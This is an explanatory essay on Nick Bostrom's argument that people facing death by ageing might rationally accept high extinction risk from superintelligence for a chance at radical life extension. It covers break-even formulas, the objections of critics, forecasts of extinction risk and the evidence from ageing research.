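# Mortality, life extension and the personal case for accepting extinction risk from AI

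## What is the choice between ageing and extinction risk?

The personal case for accepting extinction risk from artificial intelligence is that someone who expects to die of ageing could reasonably accept a substantial chance of AI killing everyone if the same technology also offered a chance of a far longer life. The philosopher Nick Bostrom raised the underlying trade-off in *Astronomical Waste* (2003) and developed it into mathematical models in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). The argument bears on whether companies and governments should hurry advanced AI, delay it or give it up. It is contentious, partly because anyone who took this gamble would also be risking everyone else's life.

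If medicine keeps improving at its usual pace, a woman of forty in ordinary health can expect to live roughly another four decades, with the last probably spent in decline. She will then die, most likely of heart disease, cancer or dementia. Her prospects would be different if an AI far more capable than any human went into use tomorrow. It might kill her and everyone else within a short time. If it did not, it would develop treatments that halt ageing and reverse the damage already done, and she could expect centuries of healthy life. The question is how likely the early death would have to be before she ought to refuse the AI and accept a later but certain death.

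Critics of the AI companies have compared building superintelligence to Russian roulette. Bostrom thinks this is misleading because a roulette player would otherwise be safe. He compares it instead to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering bypass surgery. Without the operation, the patient may have several months to live, with a small daily risk of a fatal heart attack that adds up. The operation carries a much larger immediate risk of death but could give them many healthy years. Whether and when to operate depends on the patient's appetite for risk, how much the later years matter to them, and whether waiting might get them a better surgeon. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want a global ban on advanced AI, called their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Bostrom answers that "if nobody builds it, everyone dies" is just as true, only more slowly, since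 about 170,000 people die every day. The analogy is incomplete, because a heart patient risks only their own life and consents to the risk.

### The terms of the gamble

AGI, short for artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches humans at nearly all mental work, and superintelligence is AI that far exceeds them. Bostrom doesn't draw an exact line between the two, and his argument doesn't require one. He needs a date for his models, so he treats the launch of superintelligence, when its makers put it into full use, as a single event. He acknowledges in a footnote that there may instead be a long series of partial deployments, and he expects his reasoning to apply then too. That seems right for the basic trade-off, but the details are less certain, because a gradual rollout might deliver some of the medicine before the most dangerous systems were running.

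Extinction risk means the probability that launching superintelligence kills everyone. This is narrower than the risk that people lose control of it, because a misaligned system, one that pursues goals its makers did not intend, might still leave many humans alive. Bostrom notes that a person could therefore tolerate a higher chance of misalignment than of extinction.

The benefit to weigh against extinction risk is radical life extension, meaning medicine that stops or reverses ageing so that people could live for centuries. Estimating this benefit requires the mortality hazard, the chance of dying per year. The hazard rises steeply with age, but if it stayed constant, life expectancy (the average number of years a person has left) would be one divided by the hazard. A constant hazard of 2.5% a year would give a life expectancy of 40 years, and one of about 0.07% would give 1,400.

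Bostrom builds his models on those two figures. The 40 years are a rough, rounded estimate, found by subtracting the median age of people now alive, a little over 30, from global life expectancy at birth, roughly 73. The estimate is slightly too low, because people who have reached 30 have already survived childhood. The 1,400 years come from the death rate of young adults in rich countries, of whom 0.05% to 0.08% die each year, mostly from accidents and other external causes. Bostrom assumes that after a successful launch nobody's annual risk of death would ever rise above theirs. The 1,400 years are an average, and under a constant risk about 7% of people would die within the first hundred years and half within about 970. The models assume that AI could reduce the risk this far, which is an open question.

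### Three ways of judging it

The woman of forty took the self-interested view, which evaluates outcomes by how they affect one's own life. The person-affecting view considers the effects on everybody who already exists. The impersonal view considers total value, including the value of lives that may never begin. On this view, extinction would be far worse than the deaths of eight billion people alone, because it would also prevent all their possible descendants from existing.

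Bostrom pointed out in 2003 that hardly any future people will be born whichever way a decision on this scale goes, so the person-affecting view covers almost none of them. Almost any large change in what happens now alters which sperm fertilises which egg, and so who is born. Apart from existing embryos and foetuses, the people of the next century have no fixed identity, so a decision today cannot help or harm any particular one of them.

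The three views can give three different answers about when to launch superintelligence. Suppose, for illustration, that it is ready today, that launching it now carries a 50% risk of extinction, and that each year of safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk.

The first case is a man in his late eighties who can expect to live six more years. Waiting a year to launch the AI would cut the extinction risk from 50% to 45%, but he has about a 15% chance of dying during that year. His chance of surviving a launch today is 50%, while his chance of surviving both the year's wait and the launch is about 47%. Judging by his own life alone, he wants the launch now, and further delay makes his position worse.

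If the living population as a whole has 40 years left on average, only about 2.5% of people would die during a year's delay. A typical person's chance of reaching the long life would therefore rise from 50% to nearly 54%. Waiting longer keeps improving that chance until the yearly gain in safety no longer makes up for the yearly deaths. By the formula in Bostrom's appendix, that happens after 9.4 years, when the extinction risk is down to about 19%. Someone who holds the person-affecting view would launch then.

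Someone who holds the impersonal view would regard a 19% risk as far too high. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom estimated that cutting existential risk (the risk of a disaster that destroys humanity or permanently cripples its prospects) by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years. By that estimate, the wait in the example should last about 170 years, until another year of safety work would lower the probability of extinction by less than a billionth. This ignores other dangers that might destroy humanity in the meantime. If they added up to a one-in-a-thousand risk each year, the best wait would be about 38 years. That is still four times as long as the person-affecting wait, and about six in ten of the people now alive would be dead by then.

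Self-interest can favour delay, depending on how many years a person has left. By the same formula, a young adult with 60 years left does best with a wait of about 13 years, longer than the best wait for the population on average.

### How the argument developed

*Astronomical Waste* argues that a utilitarian, who wants the greatest total well-being, should put preventing extinction ahead of speeding up technology. Bostrom estimated that the stars of the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, could support so many people that each second of delay in settling them forgoes more than ten trillion possible lives. This seems to favour developing technology as fast as possible, but because galaxies last for billions of years, a delay of a few decades loses only a tiny fraction of the future, while extinction loses all of it. One per cent of a billion years is 10 million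 years, which is evidently why he considered a one-percentage-point reduction in extinction risk worth a delay of that length.

Later in the same paper he counted only people now alive. If none of them will live to enjoy the benefits of space colonization, extinction would deprive them of an average of perhaps 40 years of life each. That would be a terrible loss, but he put it in the same range as world poverty, hunger and disease, and thought that a person-affecting utilitarian would have no simple rule about which to fight first. Then he allowed for a breakthrough in life extension. He argued that technological forecasts have such a poor record that nobody is entitled to put the chance of one arriving in time below about 1%, and that even a 1% chance of an enormous good counts for a lot. To benefit, people now alive would need humanity to survive and would also need to live long enough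 themselves. So a utilitarian of this kind "would have to balance the risk of people dying of old age" against the risk of a catastrophe that ends the species. This outlines the whole later argument, but he gave no numbers to show how the balance comes out.

Bostrom's *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies* (2014) also argues, in its chapter on strategy, that people who care only about those now alive have reason to favour faster technological progress. *Superintelligence 27*, a summary written for an online reading group in 2015, explains that people alive now are at risk of dying within the century and advanced technology may save them. From the impersonal perspective, the same chapter favours slower progress in computer hardware, because better hardware would bring machine intelligence sooner and let its builders succeed with less understanding of what they had built. The reading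 group's summary adds a complication that Bostrom took up a decade later. Once some other technology offers people a modest chance of very long life, those who care only about the living should become cautious again, since they would lose much more in an extinction.

*A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) was the first to model this trade. It compared the one-off risk of launching AGI with the risks that accumulate while humanity waits. Binder was surprised how easily an extinction risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity. Binder added that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept worse odds, so spreading safety techniques might not always make the world safer. Presumably, safer technology might lead a selfish actor to launch when they would otherwise have thought it too dangerous. In November 2023 a user of LessWrong, a discussion site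 where much of the debate about AI risk takes place, posted *Saying the quiet part out loud*, which stated the selfish case for accepting the risk as a personal wish and described it as close to taboo.

Bostrom's 2026 working paper made the person-affecting version explicit and calculable. In its simplest model, launching at once and never launching have equal expected value when the extinction risk is about 97%. Later models let safety improve with time, discount distant years, allow for a better quality of life after launch, and make each added year worth less than the one before. Bostrom summarises the result as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means moving quickly until AGI exists, then perhaps pausing briefly before full deployment. He leaves out what he calls arcane considerations, such as simulation theory, alien civilisations and the moral status of digital minds, though he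 thinks they are relevant.

He also leaves out the impersonal view, the omission that has drawn the sharpest criticism. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, who counts Bostrom among his chief influences on AI, objects in a reply to the paper, *Full speed ahead!*, that focusing only on people alive today is very uncharacteristic of a writer who helped to found longtermism, the view that the far future should weigh heavily in what we do now. He thinks that disclaiming the wider question lets Bostrom publish a reckless conclusion while keeping the option of disowning it. The change is smaller than this objection suggests, since the 2003 paper already contained the person-affecting reasoning, though as a qualification to a paper about safety, whereas in 2026 it fills the paper. In his preface to the LessWrong version, also titled *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom explains that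 he had planned an impersonal analysis too but left it out for reasons of length, for future work "which might never get done". He adds that any overall judgement about timing would have to include other important factors. In the PDF, Bostrom writes that it becomes "clear" that an individual's life expectancy is higher if superintelligence comes reasonably soon. On LessWrong he writes "plausible" instead, which is the safer claim given how much the models assume.

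### The people who decide the pace

A private person's answer to this question has little effect on what happens, but a few people's answers may matter a great deal. Bostrom distinguishes the time it takes to build AGI, which he thinks depends largely on technical difficulty and competition, from any pause between building it and deploying it. In some scenarios, company leaders or policymakers might deliberately choose the length of that pause. They are mortal too, and a launch could affect whether they die of old age.

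Haggstrom thinks Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has more influence than almost anyone over the race to superintelligence, and therefore over whether Haggstrom himself, who is 58, lives to be 65. He suspects that glory and ambition motivate Amodei, and does not mention a fear of dying. Bostrom also lists glory, profit and influence among the private reasons someone might want AGI early, and remarks that an old person with a beloved grandchild may prefer a slower course than would be best for their own prospects. So a leader's age alone is a poor guide to what that leader wants.

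A selfish leader would not necessarily rush to launch, either. Bostrom argues that the old, the sick, the poor and the miserable have the most to gain from an early launch, while people who are comfortable and secure do better by waiting. The heads of AI companies are rich, and many are in early or middle adulthood. Bostrom also describes how mortality could produce endless delay. If the people in charge always come from a group that is neither very old nor very sick, each generation may find it prudent to wait a few more decades, and by then a new group with its own reasons for waiting will have taken over.

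## How much extinction risk would a longer life expectancy justify?

In Bostrom's simplest model, humanity either launches superintelligence today or never launches it. If it never does, the average person alive has 40 years left. If it launches today, everyone dies at once with probability x, and everyone's life expectancy rises to 1,400 years with probability 1 − x.

People who die at the launch get no further years, so launching is worth (1 − x) × 1,400 years on average. That beats never launching when

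(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

Dividing both sides by 1,400 gives 1 − x > 0.0286, so x has to be below about 97.1%. This is the break-even risk, the extinction risk at which launching now and never launching have equal expected value. At that level, a launch has a 34 in 35 chance of killing everyone, but the remaining 1 in 35 chance of a 1,400-year life expectancy is still worth 40 expected years.

### The general formula

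Bostrom also gives a version that works for any death rates and allows life after the launch to be better or worse than life now. The mortality hazard is m0 before the launch and m1 after a successful launch. If these hazards are constant, the two life expectancies are 1/m0 and 1/m1. The positive weights q0 and q1 represent the quality of life before and after. Multiplying years by their weight gives quality-adjusted life-years, in which better years count for more.

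Without a launch, the average person can expect q0/m0 of these years. With one, they can expect (1 − x) × q1/m1. Launching comes out ahead when

x < 1 − (q0 × m1) / (q1 × m0)

Only the ratios matter here, so doubling the quality of later life has exactly the same effect as doubling its length.

The 97% result assumes that the two qualities are equal, that m0 is 1/40, and that m1 is 1/1,400, the hazard of a healthy young adult in a rich country. Bostrom's range for that hazard gives life expectancies from 1,250 to 2,000 years, but the break-even risk only varies between 96.8% and 98%. The result depends much more on whether medicine could hold people at a young adult's death rate at all.

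Bostrom also considers a modest case in which superintelligence adds only 20 years, perhaps because the ageing process itself is hard to treat. Then (1 − x) × 60 has to exceed 40, so the break-even risk falls to a third. The table below gives his results for 60 and 1,400 years, along with two cases in between calculated with the same formula.

| Life expectancy after a successful launch | Later life as good as now | Twice as good | Ten times as good |
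|---|---|---|---|
| 60 years | 33.3% | 66.7% | 93.3% |
| 100 years | 60% | 80% | 96% |
| 200 years | 80% | 90% | 98% |
| 1,400 years | 97.1% | 98.6% | 99.7% |

If a successful launch gave people 1,400 years of life, age would make little difference to the extinction risk they could accept. A man in his late eighties with six years left would break even at a risk of 99.6%, and a young adult with 60 years left at 95.7%. If the launch added only 20 years to each life, the highest acceptable risk would be 77% for the older man and 25% for the young adult.

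### Why almost any risk passes

The acceptable risk is so high because the 1,400 years a person could expect to live after a safe launch are 35 times the 40 years they would give up. Each percentage point of survival adds 14 years to life expectancy, so a 3% chance of survival gives 42 years, more than the 40 given up. Life expectancy is 700 years at a 50% risk and 140 years at a 90% risk, although at 90% everyone would die in nine launches out of ten.

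Hardly anyone who has estimated the risk puts it above 97%. According to *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), a paper on whether rival states would do better to pause, median forecasts of human extinction from superintelligence are often around 5%. Some people who work on AI are far more worried, and a note in the essay *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) lists several of their estimates. Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, thought the chance of extinction within a decade was above 10%. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, said about 50%, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years without regulation or a coordinated slowdown.

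These figures are the chances that extinction happens within some period, or at all, whereas x is the chance that it happens given a launch. If a forecaster thinks superintelligence may never arrive, their x is higher than their headline number. Still, all the figures are well below the 97% limit. If the launch added only 20 years, Irving's and Williams's figures would exceed the limit. So the result depends mostly on whether the launch adds 20 years or 1,360, and very little on the forecasts of danger, which are what people usually argue about.

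Bostrom calls his assumptions conservative because superintelligence might also prevent accidents and infections, and people might one day copy their minds and keep backups. His life expectancy estimate is conservative, but raising it from 1,400 years to 14,000 would only move the break-even risk from 97.1% to 99.7%. The break-even risk could fall much further if his assumptions are too optimistic.

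He thinks the tolerable probability of misalignment, as distinct from extinction, is plausibly as high as 100%. Suppose misalignment is certain and half of all misaligned launches kill everyone. Then x is 50%, and the launch passes easily. But it passes only if the survivors get the 1,400 years. If a misaligned system left them with the same 40 years as before, average life expectancy would fall to 20 years, and launching would be a bad bet.

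### Break-even is not the same as acceptable

Bostrom says his model is only meant to show that, under its assumptions, launching raises life expectancy at extinction risks of up to 97%. When a reader took it to mean that a 97% risk is acceptable, Bostrom replied that calling it "acceptable" would risk being highly misleading. He said the model leaves out many important factors, including how the gains and losses fall on different people and the possibility that later years are worth less than earlier ones.

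The reader's interpretation is understandable, because the headings of the paper's first two tables are "Acceptable AI-risk" followed by the assumed life expectancy. The abstract also describes high probabilities of catastrophe as "often worth accepting", although that refers to the later models as well. Bostrom's reply better describes what the arithmetic supports. An average can rise while nearly every possible outcome gets worse, so a life expectancy can't settle whether to accept such a bet. He told another critic that he would not argue that the person-affecting view is correct, or that it is the view he would endorse all things considered. He thinks it may be part of a more plausible view, and is therefore worth working out separately.

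### Roulette or surgery

The title of Hunt and Yampolskiy's 2023 article, *Building Superintelligence Is Riskier Than Russian Roulette*, makes the comparison that Bostrom rejects. They believe that AIs can't be controlled once they can improve their own abilities. If losing control also meant extinction, the risk of extinction would be close to 100%, and launching would not be justified even under Bostrom's formula.

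Bostrom's contrast between the roulette player, who is safe if he declines to play, and the heart patient is less sharp than it looks, because the roulette player will also die eventually. If he is in his thirties, he has about 40 years left, the same as the average person in the model. Ordinary roulette, however, doesn't extend the survivor's life. If surviving gave him 1,400 years, then by Bostrom's formula he should play even with five of the six chambers loaded, since a one-in-six chance of 1,400 years is worth about 233 years. If surviving gave him 60 years, he would break even with two chambers loaded.

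The surgery comparison depends on the operation working very well, and some of its urgency comes from the patient being close to death. If the surgery fails, Bostrom's patient loses only several months. The average person in his model would lose four decades, and is closer to a healthy adult who learns that a disease will kill them at 73. Most people in that position would want a reason to have the operation now rather than later.

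The comparison also assumes that there is no other treatment and that somebody knows the odds. Surgeons can estimate the risk of a bypass from past operations, but nobody has launched a superintelligence before, so x can only be a judgement.

Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, objected on LessWrong that the analysis ignores the patient's preferences and leaves the decision about surgery to a utilitarian planner. People want their children to be happy and the world to continue, he pointed out, and a count of quality-adjusted years leaves this out. Bostrom replied that the patient presumably makes the final decision, but that someone can still analyse the trade-offs to help them choose. That is a fair defence of doing the calculation, but it doesn't address the problem that billions of people would undergo the surgery at once, including some who would refuse it.

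### The assumptions behind the 97%

This result assumes that the choice is between launching now and never launching. Launching now may be better than never launching but still much worse than launching in ten years. In the earlier example of a 50% risk that shrinks by a tenth each year, launching at once passes the 97% test, but the average person would do better to wait until the risk is about 19%. The break-even risk is therefore an upper limit on what anyone should accept for the sake of a longer life, and the sensible limit can be far lower when waiting is possible.

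The simple model also assumes that people without superintelligence have 40 years left, whatever happens in medicine. One LessWrong commenter considered biotechnology the most reasonable alternative way of saving lives, and complained that Bostrom treated it as a side case without estimating how likely it was to succeed. Even if ordinary progress doubled the remaining 40 years to 80, the break-even risk would only fall to 94%. For it to fall to 50%, medicine without superintelligence would have to give people 700 more years. Bostrom agrees that progress in longevity medicine would be a good way to make a longer wait worthwhile, but notes that it has been slow so far.

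The model also weights every year equally, so a year in the thirteenth century of someone's life is worth as much to them now as next year. People may not value their years this way, and the result is sensitive to this assumption. About 93% of the expected 1,400 years come after the first century. If a person counted only the next hundred years, their break-even risk would be 62%.

The calculation also assumes that a successful launch gives everyone the long life. If only one person in ten got the treatment and the rest lived out their ordinary 40 years, the average after a successful launch would be 176 years and the break-even risk 77%. If one person in a hundred got it, the break-even risk would be about 25%. Any extinction risk would be too much for the people left out, since they would gain nothing from a successful launch. The personal case for an early launch therefore depends on how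 likely a person is to be treated. A delay in treatment would matter much less. If the medicine arrived ten years after the launch, while people went on dying at the usual rate, the break-even risk would only fall to about 96%.

Finally, the model assumes that people lose only their own remaining years if humanity goes extinct. It leaves out any concern that there will be no descendants, and any possibility of fates worse than death. Several LessWrong commenters objected to one or both of these omissions. One argued that an AI controlled by a few powerful people could leave many others in inescapable servitude, and that such outcomes are typical when attempts to make AI safe narrowly fail.

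An extra term in the formula can stand for either concern. Let V be how much worse a failed launch is than losing one's remaining life, measured in years of one's own life. The break-even risk becomes 1,360 / (1,400 + V). Someone who cares about humanity's survival as much as about their own 40 years has a V of 40, and their break-even risk is still 94%. At a V of 1,400 it is 49%. It falls to 5% only when V reaches 25,800 years, or 645 times the person's own remaining life. Only a strong concern for the survival of the species therefore changes Bostrom's conclusion. This may be why Binder, who asked in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* what gamble would be rational for humanity, was thinking of risks of a few per cent. Binder also warned that any such figure is necessarily very speculative.

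People disagree about how large V is for most people. One critic on LessWrong thought that concern for humanity's future was strong and almost universal, and pointed to climate policy, which plans decades ahead, and to rules for storing nuclear waste for centuries. Another commenter doubted this, because birth rates are falling and emissions keep rising. Bostrom mostly shared this doubt, at least about governments, which spend much less on such things than on comforts for people now alive. The first critic also made an argument that doesn't depend on how much people care about the future. If the reasoning for accepting extinction risk is sound, every earlier generation should also have staked humanity's survival on a slim chance of immortality. If they had been able to take that bet and had done so, probably nobody would be alive now.

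## Could advanced AI extend life, and could medicine do it without AI?

The 97% break-even risk takes for granted that everyone who survives the launch of superintelligence goes on to a life expectancy of 1,400 years. A survivor could miss out because ageing resists even a superintelligence, because they die before the treatment is ready, or because they can't get it. Let s be the chance that a survivor does get radical life extension, and suppose that the others live out their ordinary 40 years. A successful launch is then worth 1,400s + 40(1 − s) years on average, and the break-even risk becomes

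1 − 40 / (1,400s + 40(1 − s))

As in the earlier example, the break-even extinction risk is 77% if s is 10% and 25% if s is 1%. It is 50% if s is about 3%. For someone who puts the extinction risk at 5%, a launch raises life expectancy if s is above about one in 650.

So even someone who doubts that life extension will work can find that the calculation favours launching a superintelligence. But the formula allows only two outcomes, 40 or 1,400 years of life, and it assumes that people have no chance of the longer life without a launch.

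### How AI might speed up biology

Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) makes the fullest argument that AI could soon lengthen lives. He has worked in biology and neuroscience, and he also runs a company that sells AI. He admits that everything he predicts could easily be wrong.

He imagines a system cleverer than a Nobel laureate in most fields, running as millions of copies that work 10 to 100 times as fast as people and direct experiments in real laboratories. He thinks more than half of biology's progress comes from a few new tools and techniques, which arrive at about one a year. The same few researchers often make several of these discoveries, which suggests to him that skill matters more than luck. Many of the discoveries also came later than they could have. For example, biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s but took another 25 years to see that they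 could use it to edit genes. Since many such discoveries don't depend on one another, the copies could pursue them at the same time.

He guesses that this would make discovery at least ten times faster, giving biologists the next 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years. He is very sceptical that a century of progress could fit into one year, because cells and animals grow at their own pace and some experiments can't begin until others have produced results.

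He expects the human lifespan to double to about 150. He notes that some drugs already raise the maximum lifespan of rats by 25% to 50%, and that some turtles live for 200 years. In January 2025 he told the World Economic Forum in Davos that a doubling was "not at all crazy" and might take five to ten years, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Sees AI-Powered Advances Doubling Human Lifespans*. He was assuming that AI could do a century's work in a decade, and that a century's work would be enough to double the lifespan.

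Bostrom assumes a lifespan far longer than 150 years. If people lived to 150, the median living person, who is a little over 30, would have about 120 years left instead of 40, which makes the break-even risk 67%. That is below Marcus Williams's forecast of 70% and not far above Geoffrey Irving's 50%, so at this lifespan, whether the risk is worth accepting depends on which forecast is right.

Amodei adds that people who live to 150 might reach "escape velocity", meaning that each round of treatment keeps them alive long enough for the next, though he says there is no guarantee that this is biologically possible. The idea goes back at least to de Grey's *Escape Velocity* (2004), which discussed a radio debate between the biologist David Sinclair and the bioethicist Leon Kass. Sinclair suggested that medicine could add only a modest amount to human life, perhaps 30%. Kass replied that modest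 success in science often leads to far more than anyone expected, and de Grey agreed with Kass. If Sinclair was right, the gain would be close to Bostrom's modest case of 20 extra years, in which the break-even risk is only a third.

A person who is unsure can average these outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose a survivor has a 5% chance of 1,400 years, a 45% chance of 120, and a 50% chance of the ordinary 40. The average is 144 years and the break-even risk is 72%. Nearly half of that average comes from the 5% chance of 1,400 years.

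### Curing diseases and stopping ageing

Amodei also argues that a doubling would be "on trend", because life expectancy rose from about 40 to about 75 in the twentieth century. He concedes that those gains came mostly from preventing early deaths, often of children, and that slowing ageing would take different treatments. This greatly weakens the comparison, because once nearly all children survive, preventing child deaths can add little more to life expectancy.

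The remaining deaths come mostly in old age, when curing diseases adds fewer years of life than one might expect. An adult's risk of dying doubles roughly every eight years, so if medicine halved the death rate at every age, an 80-year-old would face the risk that a 72-year-old faces now, and people would gain about eight years of life. Amodei thinks AI could cut deaths from cancer by 95% or more. If it did the same for every cause of death at every age, people would gain about 35 years, and the break-even risk would be 47%. To get anywhere near 1,400 years, medicine would have to stop the risk of dying from rising with age.

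The demographer S. Jay Olshansky compares treating one disease after another to a game of Whac-a-Mole in which more moles come up, and faster, the longer people live. In 2024 he and his colleagues published a study of death rates from 1990 to 2019 in the eight countries where people live longest, plus the United States and Hong Kong. According to Scientific American's *Human Longevity May Have Reached its Upper Limit*, they found that life expectancy was rising more slowly than before in almost all of these places. Even in Hong Kong, which has the longest-lived population, only 12.8% of girls and 4.4% of boys born in 2019 can expect to reach 100.

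Olshansky's team concluded that radical life extension is implausible this century unless new technologies address ageing itself. By radical life extension they meant life expectancy continuing to rise by about three years a decade, as it did for most of the twentieth century, which is much more modest than living for centuries. William Mair, a Harvard biologist, pointed out in Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Life expectancy may be reaching upper limits—for now* (2024) that average life expectancy rose over the study period while maximum lifespan did not change.

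Other demographers have found the same slowdown by different methods. *Cohort mortality forecasts indicate signs of deceleration in life expectancy gains* (Andrade, Camarda and Pifarré i Arolas, 2025) forecasts the lifespans of people born between 1939 and 2000 in 23 rich countries. If the trend of the early twentieth century had continued, people born in 1980 in the best-performing country would live to 100 on average. All six forecasting methods gave gains 37% to 52% smaller than that trend, and none gave an average lifespan of 100 for any birth year studied. More than half of the slowdown came from smaller reductions in deaths before the age of five, which are now so rare that there is little left to gain. Some of the methods had underestimated the lifespans of an earlier generation, but by too little to explain the whole slowdown.

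Bonnet, Alliger and colleagues (2026) are more hopeful in *Potential and challenges for sustainable progress in human longevity*. Across 450 regions of western Europe, yearly gains in life expectancy fell by about half between the 1990s and 2019. But the regions with the highest life expectancy kept gaining about two and a half months a year for men and one and a half for women, with little sign of a ceiling. Even at the men's rate, life expectancy would rise by only about eight years over four decades. If everyone alive gained all eight, the break-even risk would fall from 97.1% to 96.6%.

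These studies are good evidence about medicine so far. They are much weaker evidence about what superintelligence could do, because nobody in the data took a drug that slowed human ageing. Olshansky's conclusion makes an exception for technology that slows ageing.

### Ageing medicine in 2026

Biologists can already slow ageing in some animals. Silencing a single gene nearly doubles the lifespan of a worm, according to *Why We Can Thrive past Seventy‐Five* (2025), an essay in favour of longer lives. Its other examples are the removal of worn-out cells that inflame the tissue around them, and cellular reprogramming, which shifts an old cell's pattern of gene activity towards that of a young one.

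Human testing of reprogramming began in 2026. Life Biosciences (2026), a Boston company that Sinclair co-founded, announced in June that it had treated the first participant in a trial of ER-100, a gene therapy for glaucoma and another disease of the optic nerve. A disabled virus carries three genes into the nerve cells of the eye, and the patient takes antibiotics for several weeks to switch the genes on. Full reprogramming would turn an adult cell back into a stem cell, so the aim is to stop partway. According to Refractor's *Anti-aging gene therapy makes old cells young again in landmark human trial*, the company left out a fourth gene because of its links to cancer. It chose the eye partly because any harm there should stay local. If the process went too far, cells could lose their specialized identity and perhaps become cancerous.

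The trial is a phase 1 study, the earliest stage of testing in people, and is meant mainly to check safety. NDTV's *Sci-Fi Becomes Reality* (2026) reported that it would involve fewer than 20 patients, each treated in one eye. Similar treatment had restored some vision in mice and monkeys. In late November, *Dr. Sinclair, ER-100, SL-100, and Longevity for Bean* (Griffin, 2026), a newsletter by an enthusiast for longevity research, still described the theory behind the treatment as unproven in people.

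Even a complete success would show only that doctors can renew one kind of cell in one small organ. Treating a whole body would be much harder. *Self‐Giving and Reflections on Life Extension* (2025), which the cancer biologist A. M. Shorrocks co-wrote, doubts that reprogramming or any other prominent proposal could let people live as long as they like. It argues that the body's systems are so closely connected that slowing ageing without serious side effects would be extremely complex. This judgement is tentative because the field is young, but the cancer risk that led the company to start with the eye supports it.

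Clinical trials could also slow progress. Amodei thinks they take so long mostly because most new drugs barely work, so researchers need thousands of patients to detect a benefit. Regulators approved the COVID vaccines, which worked very well, in nine months. But those trials could show results quickly because people were catching COVID every day, whereas ageing takes decades. He says researchers developing drugs against ageing need a faster way to learn from each attempt, and guesses that the most important missing tool may be a reliable biological measure of ageing, one that would improve only if a drug really made people younger.

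The length of a trial would also depend on who was in it. Of a thousand people in their late eighties with a 15% yearly risk of death, about 150 would die within a year. If a treatment gave them the death rate of young adults, at most one or two would die, so a one-year trial would be enough to show the effect. A drug that slowed ageing in healthy 40-year-olds might take decades to test. Trials would therefore be a small obstacle to the full rejuvenation that Bostrom has in mind, but a serious one for gentler treatments, which seem more likely to come first.

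### Long life without superintelligence

If medicine can conquer ageing by itself, people have less reason to gamble on a launch. Let b be the chance that a person now alive would get the 1,400 years without superintelligence. Never launching is then worth 1,400b + 40(1 − b) years, and the break-even risk is

1 − (1,400b + 40(1 − b)) / (1,400s + 40(1 − s))

The table shows how the two chances work together.

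| Chance of long life without superintelligence (b) | s = 100% | s = 50% | s = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 97% | 94% | 77% |
| 1% | 96% | 93% | 70% |
| 5% | 92% | 85% | 39% |
| 10% | 87% | 76% | 0% |

The break-even risk depends on how many times likelier a long life becomes after a launch. For someone certain that superintelligence would greatly extend life, a 5% chance that ordinary medicine would do so without it barely lowers the break-even risk. For someone who gives superintelligence only a 10% chance, the same 5% halves the break-even risk. People who doubt that a superintelligence could beat ageing therefore can't ignore a small chance that ordinary medicine will, though they will probably think that chance is very small as well.

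Bostrom considers what might happen if death rates fell before the launch. In his example, people become confident that age-related decline will slow by 90% within five years. It might then make sense to wait 50 years, until safety research had made the risk minimal. People would die at the usual rate for the first five years and at a tenth of that rate for the next 45, so about as many would die during the whole wait as now die in nine and a half years. He adds that the treatment wouldn't have to exist yet, because a foreseeable one would raise people's life expectancy immediately.

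He also calculates the best wait if death rates fell to 1 in 1,400 as soon as AGI was ready, before it was deployed. With a discount rate of 3% a year, which makes distant years count for less, the best wait becomes longer, but not dramatically. Discounting is then a stronger reason to hurry than the few remaining deaths. At 1.5%, the waits are longer, especially when the danger is very high at the start.

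Bostrom never estimates how likely such a breakthrough is, as readers on LessWrong complained. One commenter said the paper covers safety research with several phases, eight scenarios and a model of safety testing, but medicine with only a few qualitative paragraphs. The commenter also argued that most of the main tables implicitly put the chance of a breakthrough near zero. Bostrom's reply added some remarks but no figures.

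The objection is fair, but the table shows that b would have to be large to overturn the conclusion for anyone who shares Bostrom's confidence in superintelligence. The demographic evidence suggests that b is small for most people now alive. Amodei's reasoning implies that human scientists would double the lifespan without AI in 50 to 100 years. By then the woman of forty would be between 90 and 140, which is probably too late, but a baby born today would be between 50 and 100. The chance might not be negligible for children, so they have less to lose from a long wait than their parents do.

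The case for launching superintelligence faces a more serious challenge if weaker AI could extend life. Bostrom accepts that a breakthrough could come from such systems, or from specialised uses of AGI that don't require full deployment. Amodei's argument makes this more plausible than Bostrom's paper suggests. If medical progress is limited by the time needed for experiments on cells, animals and patients, then beyond some point a more intelligent AI would save little time, and a weaker and perhaps safer system might deliver most of the benefit. But the system Amodei describes is smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields and runs as millions of copies, so it may be dangerous enough that switching it on would amount to the launch.

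Bostrom expects systems just short of AGI to be of little help in the short term, because new medicines have to go through trials and then reach enough people to matter. If death rates change sharply around that time, he thinks they are more likely to rise, since the same systems could help people make biological weapons or set off a major war. But trials would also delay any medicines a superintelligence invented, unless regulators or the superintelligence itself found a way around them.

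### Who would get the treatment, and when

Bostrom's point that the poor gain most from an early launch holds only if they get the treatment. Suppose a poor person with 20 years left has a 5% chance of getting it after a successful launch, and a rich person with 45 years left has a 95% chance. The poor person's break-even risk is 78% and the rich person's is 97%, so the rich person should accept more risk despite having more years to lose. Bostrom puts most questions about who benefits outside the scope of his paper, but he says that citizens of the country that leads AGI development might benefit more than others, and that people who take part in a successful launch might gain disproportionate profits and glory.

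Recent trends give some reason to expect that life extension would benefit people unequally at first. Bonnet and colleagues note that death rates generally fall faster among better-off groups than among the worst-off. *Understanding changes to life expectancy and inequalities in the UK* (2025) describes how life expectancy in many rich countries has grown much more slowly since about 2012, while the gaps between groups have widened. Amodei is more optimistic. He thinks medicines, once developed, generally reach people more successfully than other new technologies do, though he leaves worldwide access an open question.

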